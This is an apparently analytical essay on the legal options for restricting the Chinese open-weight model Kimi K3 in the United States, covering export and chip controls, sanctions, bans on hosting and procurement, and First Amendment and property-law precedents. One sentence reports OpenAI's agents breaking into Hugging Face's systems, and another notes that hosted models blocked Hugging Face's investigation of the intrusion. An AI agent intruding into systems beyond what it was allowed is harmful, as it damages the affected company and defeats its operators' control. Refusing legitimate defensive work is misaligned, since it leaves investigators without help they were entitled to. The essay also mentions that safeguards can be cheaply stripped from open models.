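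Controlling hardware is more promising for large models. Running Kimi K3 takes a whole server of expensive chips, and a chip sold to one customer cannot also go to another. Chip licences can also restrict weights. A January 2026 rule on sales of certain NVIDIA chips to China requires foreign cloud companies to promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips.

Chip controls have a mixed record, though. An article in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of restrictions. Yet the largest Chinese models used only about a fifth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the draft catalogue, and ChinaTalk describes their developers as short of computing power. The controls may have made training harder without preventing strong results. They can do almost nothing about a small model that runs on a home computer.

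Officials could also control what a model produces. Another article in Just Security argues that a missile design is restricted information whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it, and tests by the Law Reform Institute indicated that publicly available models could produce such material. On this view, a person could lawfully keep an open-weight model and still need a licence to send one of its answers abroad. This avoids the problem of recalling weights, but nobody else would know what the person had asked a model on a private computer. Officials could therefore enforce the rule mainly when someone sent a design to a buyer they were already watching.

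## Kimi K3 and the American proposals against Chinese open weights

American export rules exempt Kimi K3's published weights, so officials who wanted to limit the model in 2026 had to look for other legal powers. They and members of Congress discussed sanctions, liability for companies that host Chinese models, bans on government purchases and compulsory disclosure. Most of these measures would restrict companies that sell, host or buy Chinese models. A private individual who already had K3 could probably keep using it under all of them.

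### The dispute from July to November 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and at first sold it only as a service. It charged $15 per million output *tokens* (pieces of text often shorter than a word), while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). American companies already used earlier Kimi models. Cursor, a coding tool, had built its Composer 2 model with Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

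On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable (training on its answers) to build K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand. Semafor reported that the government was threatening sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose them on Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

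Moonshot said K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. That total covers several companies, so it doesn't show how much Fable contributed to K3. Fable also came back from its June shutdown only about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to train on its answers after it returned. But developers can use another model's answers late in training, and Moonshot could have used older American models too.

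Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, five days after the accusation. In September, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) said the administration was reportedly considering two further measures. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The other was an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times reported a milder plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. On 20 November two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations.

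### Kimi K3's licence

K3's licence lets anyone use, copy, change and pass on the weights, and most companies can run the model for their own work without paying. But a company that sells access to AI models, which the licence calls a "Model as a Service" business, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. The clause, which Willison quotes, requires the agreement before the company uses K3 or a derivative "for any commercial purpose". Read literally, that includes commercial work inside the company as well as the service it sells.

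Amazon would exceed that threshold even if it earned nothing from K3, and Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low". Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was much less demanding. It required a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2".

Under the older licence, a cloud company could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. With K3, a large cloud company needs a contract with Moonshot and will probably have to share revenue. Webster and Xu argue that this makes American restrictions easier to apply, because a contract with a Chinese company is plainly a business transaction and a free download may not be. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reported that analysts expected few users to run K3 on their own hardware, so a ban on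 these contracts could affect most American use of the model.

A cloud company could respond by running K3 without a contract. This would break the licence, but to enforce it Moonshot would have to sue in an American court and show that it had enforceable rights in the weights. To stop Americans from using K3, and not just from paying Moonshot, the government would have to ban cloud services from running it.

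### Bans on importing and hosting

Senator Josh Hawley made the broadest proposal in January 2025, soon after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 alarmed American investors. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. Congress has not passed the bill.

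Downloading K3 from a server in China would arguably count as importing it. Someone in Ohio who downloads it from a server in Virginia may have imported nothing, because the file entered the country when somebody uploaded it to that server. A court could treat every download of a Chinese model as an import, but that would stretch the word's ordinary meaning. The import ban also would not stop an American from giving a copy to a neighbour, or from keeping and using one already in the country.

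Liability for hosts would come closer to a ban on distribution. An order covering only download sites such as Hugging Face would make copies harder to get. An order that also covered cloud companies that run K3 for paying customers would affect many more people, since few can run K3 themselves.

A person with K3 on their own hardware could keep using it under either version. But unless the order exempted private storage, a company that rents out storage might delete a customer's private copy to avoid liability.

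The president's order would also need a legal basis to make hosts liable. The most likely basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, but it has an exemption for information.

### The Entity List and sanctions

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop anyone from downloading K3. American suppliers would need a licence to send Moonshot chips, software or technology covered by the export rules, but the list doesn't restrict what a listed company sends to Americans. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, but in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China still described the weights of its newest open model as publicly available.

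Sanctions would go further. The Treasury could freeze Moonshot's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. A cloud company could then not sign the agreement that K3's licence requires or pay Moonshot under an existing one.

Sanctions might in theory cover possession too. During a declared emergency, IEEPA allows the president to ban the "holding" and "use" of property in which a foreigner has any interest. The government could argue that Moonshot has an interest in all copies of K3 because its licence still applies to them.

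A similar argument failed in the case of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned the service, including code that nobody could change or remove from the network it ran on. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this code was not property because nobody could own or control it. The Treasury had already told Americans that they could copy the service's open-source code and post it online for others to read.

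Someone with a copy of K3 could likewise say that Moonshot no longer controls it. But Moonshot sets terms for using K3 and makes money under them, so its interest is easier to show than anyone's interest in Tornado Cash's code.

### The exemption for information

IEEPA also bars the president from using the powers it grants to regulate or ban, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials (50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3)). The exemption applies whether or not the trade is commercial, and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. The Treasury can therefore sanction a foreign publisher, but it can't use IEEPA to stop Americans from importing a book the publisher has already produced.

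Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading an open model might count as an exempt transfer of information, Webster and Xu report. His argument is reasonable, since K3's weights are a finished file that anyone can read as numbers and study, and the exemption's list of examples is not exhaustive. The government could reply that people download K3 to use it as they would a machine, and that nobody reads its 2.8 trillion numbers for what they express. Courts have not yet settled whether the exemption covers model weights.

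The closest precedent is the first attempt to ban TikTok. In September 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to order app stores to stop offering the app and its updates, but people who already had it could keep it. Judge Carl Nichols blocked the order hours before it was due to take effect. He found that it probably restricted the exchange of informational materials at least indirectly, despite the government's argument that it was regulating business transactions, not videos.

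That reasoning only partly helps K3's users, because TikTok carries videos that people made for others to watch, and those fit the exemption much better than weights do. But if weights are information, the words "directly or indirectly" would make it hard for the government to avoid the exemption by letting people download K3 and then punishing them for keeping it.

The exemption would be less useful to a cloud company with a Moonshot contract. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally do not extend it to materials that are unfinished when a deal is made, or to services such as marketing and business consulting. A company might therefore be allowed to download K3 but not to pay Moonshot for technical support or early access to K4.

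Congress can also pass a law that does not rely on IEEPA. Its April 2024 TikTok law made app stores and hosting companies liable for supplying the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, but did not penalize users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A similar law could forbid hosts from supplying Chinese weights, although the constitutional limits might differ for a file that runs without any connection to China.

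### The Kaspersky order

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying antivirus software to Americans. It used the ICTS rule, which covers information and communications technology from countries the government calls foreign adversaries. Webster and Xu mention the same rule as a possible way to restrict K3.

The ban took effect in two stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply the banned products to Americans. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing customers. Other companies had to stop reselling the software or building it into their own products. Customers could keep the software they had, and the department promised not to penalise them for using it, though it urged them to switch.

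The department chose not to restrict users. The 2019 executive order behind the ICTS rule covers "use" as well as acquiring, importing and installing, so the department could have tried to ban Americans from running the software.

Most of the effect of an order against antivirus software comes from banning updates, because a program that has gone a month without them can't detect much of the malware written that month. K3 needs no updates, so an identical order against Moonshot would leave existing copies working as well as before.

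Kaspersky could also change the software on its customers' computers remotely. In September 2024 it replaced its own program on many American machines with one from another company. Moonshot has no such access to downloaded copies of K3.

The ICTS rule applies only to transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and a service contract can create that interest. K3's licence therefore makes the rule easier to use against large cloud companies. It would be harder to use against someone who downloaded the file for free and never contacted Moonshot. That person could also try to invoke IEEPA's exemption for information, because the rule relies on IEEPA.

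### Government purchases and compulsory disclosure

A government can ban a model from its own computers far more easily than from private ones, because it can inspect its own without a search warrant and order staff to delete the file. According to Sharma, a defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' systems.

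Zhou reports that two proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department's use of models from ten companies, including Moonshot. It would also cover models "substantially derived" from those companies' models through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging.

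That definition would prevent a supplier from renaming K3 and selling it to the Pentagon. It would be harder to apply to Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early data for Inkling's later training. Whether this makes Inkling "substantially" derived from Kimi depends on how much that data affected the model, and a buyer can't determine that from the weights.

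The House committees proposed banning Chinese models from all federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Yeni Safak, they also proposed an AI bill of materials, which would list the models and components inside a product. The infrastructure proposal came closest to banning private use. Under it, an electricity company would have to take K3 out of its control room, but not necessarily delete a copy from a research computer.

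The disclosure plan would let companies use Chinese models but require them to disclose this on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but in November it was unclear whether it had much support. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and used its few Chinese ones through American providers.

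Publicity alone may change what a company does. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, so it has another reason to stop using Kimi. A company can also disclose only what it knows, and a firm that buys a customer service tool may not know which model the supplier used.

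| Measure | What it would restrict | Could a private person who has K3 keep using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | Importing Chinese AI, arguably including downloads | Yes, if the copy was already in the country |
| Liability for hosts | Hosting for download, selling access, or both | Yes, on their own hardware |
| Entity List | Supplying Moonshot with American technology | Yes |
| Sanctions | Contracts with Moonshot and payments to it | Probably, though IEEPA also mentions "holding" and "use" |
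| Order like Kaspersky's | New supply, updates, resale and use in other products | Yes |
| Procurement ban | Government purchases and use, and some contractors' work | Yes, outside the covered work |
| Compulsory disclosure | Using Chinese models without saying so | Yes, but a company would have to disclose it |

### Arguments over a ban

The administration's complaint was mostly about theft. Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP", and a government has good reason to punish a company that uses fake accounts to copy a competitor. But if Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, stopping an American start-up from downloading K3 would not undo the copying. Sanctions fit the complaint better, because they would reduce Moonshot's revenue and mostly spare people who run the model for themselves.

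Technology companies objected to broad restrictions in two letters. On 22 July, the investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that nearly half the founders in a survey used open-weight models in their products. They warned that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept access. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others made a similar argument about competition. Like Nvidia, Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models, because it rents out computing power to run them.

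The House committees replied that low prices would make the United States dependent on China. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The comparison is weaker for weights a company already has. Moonshot can't switch them off, as Sharma notes, so the dependence is mainly on the next release. A company that keeps K3 is better protected if China later restricts its best models.

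The committees also warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing, and that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called their account of the risks to companies using Chinese models "a bit handwavy", because any model might have flaws that tests miss. DoorDash told the committees that it treats Chinese models' outputs as untrusted and checks their files with hashes. The investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies it examined.

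In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, doubted that most companies would be so careful and said that firms would ignore security to save money. This is a good argument for security standards, but it also applies to a badly run American model. Both Uren and the committees wanted better American open-weight models, which would give companies a reason to switch without a ban.

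In an Atlantic Council article, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras argued that the government should regulate "conduct, not code", and that it could prosecute fraud and theft of trade secrets, restrict chips and decline to buy Chinese models. He wrote that a ban would raise awkward questions about an American firm that runs a model on its own servers, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe.

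Prosecuting fraud would do nothing about a released model that helps criminals attack computers, but the same ability can help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because other companies' hosted models had blocked the work. A ban on using such models would have taken that option away from Hugging Face.

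Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban, although it had accused Chinese developers of distillation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Critics said that only large companies could afford the tests. Anthropic's answer was to exempt smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) supported this structure but argued that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

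The United States can't make Moonshot wait for an American test before publishing in China. It could only forbid American companies from supplying a model that had not passed the test.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued for such a ban on models that fail a safety review. One objection is that a review is pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replied that people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning. This only partly answers the objection, because the company running a closed model can close the account of any customer who does this. Reviewers could answer it better by testing the open model with its safeguards already removed.

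The other objection is that a ban could not be enforced. The journalist Tony Peng argued that published weights spread within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replied that people would still need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can be enforced against both. He is largely right about K3, but not about models small enough to run on a home computer.

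MacCarthy compared his ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, some of which also forbid possession. But the enforcement he described relies on hosts and cloud companies, so it would work just as well if the law let people keep their copies. He accepted that computers outside the United States would remain a problem and proposed cooperating with China on the most dangerous models.

### The turn to computing power

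By early December the US government had restricted the computing power that Chinese companies use to train new models, but it had not banned their published weights. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Guidance on 1 December gave some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

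Moonshot depends heavily on overseas computing. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of it could stretch the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. In that case, K4 might not arrive until about the middle of 2027. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

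Limits on computing power can delay future models, which a ban on K3 could not do, but they have no effect on copies of K3. If Chinese developers publish fewer strong models, people may even use their copies of K3 for longer.

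## What the American constitution allows: speech, private possession and property

If Congress banned the distribution of Kimi K3's weights, someone would probably challenge the ban under the US Constitution. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Under both amendments, a ban on sharing a file is easier to defend than a ban on keeping it. The Supreme Court has let people keep some films at home even though selling them is illegal. It has also upheld a ban on selling certain goods, partly because their owners could keep them.

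### Source code as speech

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled the export of encryption software as it did weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code and a paper about it. The department refused permission for both, and he sued.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The licence requirement was therefore a *prior restraint*, which stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The judges did not decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, is also speech.

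*Bernstein* has no legal force today because the full Ninth Circuit cancelled the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The dispute ended without a new ruling after the government relaxed its encryption rules. People still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech", but Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the case supports the much narrower claim that a file can be speech even though it is code.

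The second encryption case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), does have legal force, but only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the code could also encrypt messages, and the government was regulating that function, so the court called for *intermediate scrutiny*. This test requires the government to have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. The Second Circuit used the same test when it upheld the order against posting DeCSS, the DVD decryption program.

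The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the reasoning in *Junger* would also protect things that are not speech. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. His objection is even stronger for model weights, which programmers cannot read the way they read source code.

### The dispute over weights

No American court has decided whether model weights are speech, and the nearest AI rulings did not involve anyone posting weights online. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a chatbot's messages to a teenager who killed himself. The company had claimed the messages were protected speech, and the case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). In March 2026 a California judge found that a state law requiring developers to describe their training data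 was probably constitutional, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports.

Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Even a skilled engineer can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are a kind of scientific data, which is also hard to read but may be protected. He answers that people use weights to run the model, and rarely as a description of anything.

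He developed the argument with the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The Supreme Court usually treats conduct as expression if someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. The three professors say that weights meet neither condition, because an automated process produces them and nobody can read them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, similarly conclude that sharing weights is conduct.

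If they are right, a ban on distributing K3 would be easy to defend. The government would need only a legitimate purpose and a plausible reason to think the ban would serve it, and a judge would not consider how many people already had the file.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions, and a ban on a released model could fall under either. One concerns people who need the weights to use the model. The government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech, and a similar rule might protect people who use AI to write or learn. Rozenshtein answers that most people use AI through a company's servers and don't need the weights. His answer works for a law that bans only downloads, but not if the government also forbids cloud companies to run K3, as some of the 2026 proposals would.

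The other exception is for people who share weights to express a view, such as opposition to AI regulation. Programmers handed out DeCSS at a courthouse for much the same reason. Rozenshtein thinks the government could still win such a case under intermediate scrutiny.

Paradis (2024) makes the opposite case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights represent a huge collection of writing that people chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that choosing and arranging other people's speech can be protected expression, even when a company uses algorithms to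 do it. Paradis thinks the same should apply to a developer's choice of training text.

He also rejects the argument about unreadable numbers, because nobody can read the data on a CD without a machine either, yet the government can't ban the music. He concludes that courts should apply *strict scrutiny*, a test few laws pass. Under it, a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict very little speech beyond what that interest requires.

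The comparison with a CD is weak, because a CD player produces the songs the musician recorded, while a language model can give opposite answers to the same question, and its developer may never have thought of either. Paradis admits that language models don't usually convey particular ideas, but he says existing law doesn't require that. His argument about choosing the training text is better, although it covers only language models. The argument could also help someone who reposts K3 but had no part in training it, just as a bookshop can invoke the First Amendment without having written the books.

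K3's Chinese origin would not necessarily defeat such a claim. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to withhold foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing.

A court could also protect K3's users without deciding that its weights are speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what an AI model writes is speech, and that a ban on the model would cut off that writing. Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, because a chatbot's answer expresses the thoughts of neither its developer nor its user. But he accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck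 down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although neither is speech.

### Proving that a late ban would help

Courts would probably settle on a standard between these positions, and intermediate scrutiny is the obvious candidate. The number of existing copies would then matter, because the government must show that the harm is real and that the law "will in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way" (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, *Intentionally Unintentional*, 2025). The wording comes from a 1994 Supreme Court case about cable television.

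Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein were defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic misuse. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have applied mainly before a model's release, when withholding the weights keeps them from nearly everyone. After release, restricting access to the weights affects only people who do not yet have a copy and would not find one elsewhere.

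The government would therefore need evidence about those people. It could cite Bengio and colleagues, who found that takedowns hinder casual malicious users. A challenger could answer that serious criminals are the danger. The government's evidence would be stronger for a model used to make sexual images of classmates than for one used by a foreign intelligence service, because many of the people who make such images are casual offenders.

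The DeCSS case helps the government here, because the program was already widespread when the Second Circuit upheld the order. Courts also give legislatures some room to predict a law's effects, so the government would not have to show that a ban would make K3 disappear.

A law under intermediate scrutiny must also leave people other good ways to communicate. A ban on K3 alone would meet this requirement, because people could use another model. Banning every open-weight model would leave far fewer alternatives, especially for someone who can't send private data to a company's servers.

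The government would have a harder time under strict scrutiny. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name, which it had found in a report that the sheriff's office left in its press room. The Supreme Court overturned the damages against the newspaper, partly because punishing someone for repeating public information seldom protects a secret. A person who reposted K3 from a site in Singapore could make a similar argument. The government could reply that it is trying to keep a tool from new users rather than protect a secret.

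Letting people keep their copies would help the government in such a case, because it makes the ban less restrictive. But a challenger could argue that officials can't believe the file is terribly dangerous if they let 10,000 people keep it. That argument seems weak to me as policy, since more copies usually mean more misuse, although judges do count exceptions against a law under strict scrutiny.

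### Orders and licences issued in advance

A law that only punishes people for sharing weights is not usually a prior restraint, because nobody has to ask permission first. If weights count as speech, a court order to take down a particular model is a prior restraint, and so is a rule against publishing weights without a licence.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried and failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Byron White added that newspapers had already begun printing the documents, so an order to stop would probably do little good.

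The government did better in 1979, when a judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. An order against one more copy of K3 would be weak from the start, because other copies are already public. But a judge might see more value in slowing the spread of a small model, because it is ready to run, while a bomb design is useful only to someone who can build the bomb.

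Licensing gives the government a better chance, according to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Even if it does protect weights, they argue, a licensing scheme could survive with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- a right to have a judge review it
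- a duty on the government to justify any refusal

The list comes largely from a 1965 case about film censorship. Mark and Scher add that a scheme may not need these safeguards if it applies regardless of what the speech is about. A test for whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon might still need them, because the result depends on what the model writes.

They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for such a test. The Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was coming. The case is less helpful than they suggest, because it concerned help given directly to named groups, whereas someone who posts weights offers them to everybody. Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the page that introduces the paper, calls the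 analysis a starting point.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This caution is sensible, because a deadline for licensing decisions and a right of appeal would burden the government far less than losing the whole scheme in court.

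Licensing suits an unreleased model better than a released one like K3. Before release, one developer applies and waits for a decision, but afterwards anyone with a copy might apply to repost the model. Officials would have no reason to treat these applicants differently, so they would in effect be making one decision about the model, and a refusal would ban its distribution.

### Keeping forbidden material at home

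In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home. Police had found them while searching the house for evidence of illegal betting. *Obscenity* is a narrow legal category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect, so the state could punish people for selling the films. But the Court held that a state may not tell a man "sitting alone in his own house, what books he may read".

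Georgia also argued that it needed to outlaw possession because distribution is hard to prove. The Court doubted that it was, and held that this would not justify the law anyway. Governments could make the same argument about weights.

Norman Reidel was charged with mailing obscene booklets to adults who had ordered them. A lower court reasoned that if people may possess such material, somebody must be allowed to deliver it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Reidel* (1971), two years after *Stanley*. It held that Stanley's right to possess obscene material came from the privacy of his home and his freedom of thought, and so did not extend to sellers.

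In 1973 the Court also refused to protect people who import obscene material or carry it on an airliner, even for their own use. So a person can lawfully keep the material at home but may have no lawful way to get it there. A ban on distributing weights would put anyone who had not downloaded the model before the ban in a similar position. The transport ruling would be awkward to apply to digital files, since someone moving house may prefer to send a file over the internet rather than carry it on a laptop.

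The Court allowed a ban on possessing child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of a boy in Clyde Osborne's home. The Court held that Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for such pictures, not to control Osborne's thoughts. Dealers had gone underground, so it was hard to stop them by pursuing only production and sale. The pictures also recorded a child's abuse, and a ban would encourage people to destroy them. Abusers sometimes used such pictures to persuade other children to take part.

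### AI images and the Anderegg ruling

Most of those reasons assume that a real child was harmed. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that only appeared to show children, which applied even if the images were not obscene.

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of obscene images of children who did not exist. Prosecutors say he sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor, but not with possessing the model.

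In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld that decision. Lee (2026) wrote in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case and that only the Supreme Court could change the rule.

The government had argued that people could use such images to groom children, and that police can't easily tell them from photographs of real abuse. The Supreme Court had already rejected those arguments in 2002, according to Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The arguments are more persuasive now because image generators have become far more realistic. Lee and another judge on the panel separately asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the question, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying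 an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants it to clarify the law.

The ruling protects very little beyond keeping the images. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford warned that prosecutors can still charge people who make the images, download them from someone else or take them out of the home, according to El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*. The judges noted that developers may have trained some models on photographs of real abuse, but lacked the evidence to decide whether that would change the result.

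### Which reasons apply to weights

*Stanley* does not protect everything a person keeps at home. In a footnote, the Court wrote that governments could still punish possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. A judge would therefore have to decide whether weights are more like a film or a gun.

Whether the government can ban private possession of model weights may depend on its reason. Banning a model because people might read objectionable opinions in private would resemble what Georgia did in Stanley v. Georgia. If the government instead bans a model because people use it to break into hospitals' computers, it is trying to protect other people, as Ohio was in Osborne v. Ohio, and it would have a good argument even if a judge thought that using a language model at home resembles reading.

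The argument that banning possession shrinks the market is weaker for K3 than for abuse images, because someone who keeps a free copy gives Moonshot no money and no reason to train K4. The argument would be stronger for models from a site that pays people to make sexual models of their classmates, because customers there do encourage production. The victim of such a model could also argue that each copy prolongs the harm, although the file is a tool for making pictures rather than a record of something that happened. If Congress copied Britain's offence of possessing models made to produce child abuse images, the law would raise these same questions.

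A possession ban would encourage some people to delete their copies, as the Court expected of the ban in *Osborne*. But that alone can't justify a ban, because the same was true of the ban in *Stanley*.

The Court based the right in *Stanley* on the privacy of the home, so it would also do little for most people who run K3, since they need rented servers or a company's data centre. It would matter most for small models on home computers.

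### Compensation for people who own a copy

The difference between selling and keeping property is especially important under the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation. Federal laws protecting eagles and migratory birds ban the sale of their feathers. A group of traders owned Native American artefacts containing feathers obtained legally before those laws, and argued that the government had taken their property by banning its sale.

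The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). It reasoned that an owner has many rights in a thing, and that losing one of them is not necessarily a taking. The traders could still "possess and transport their property", give it away, leave it to their heirs, or charge people to see it. The Court also accepted that a ban on all sales was easier to enforce, because a dealer could pass off new feathers as old ones. Copies of K3 made before a ban would be even harder to tell from copies made after it.

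A ban on distributing weights would be stricter in one respect, because the owner could not give away a copy. But the owner of K3 could still run it, which is usually more valuable than being able to give it away. If the law also let companies offer the model as a service, they could still earn money from it, much as the traders could charge admission. A cloud company forbidden to offer the model would have a stronger claim, though lost profits alone rarely amount to a taking.

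Compulsory surrender is much riskier for the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that a federal programme required them to hand over. The Court distinguished the case from *Andrus*, where the owners had kept their goods.

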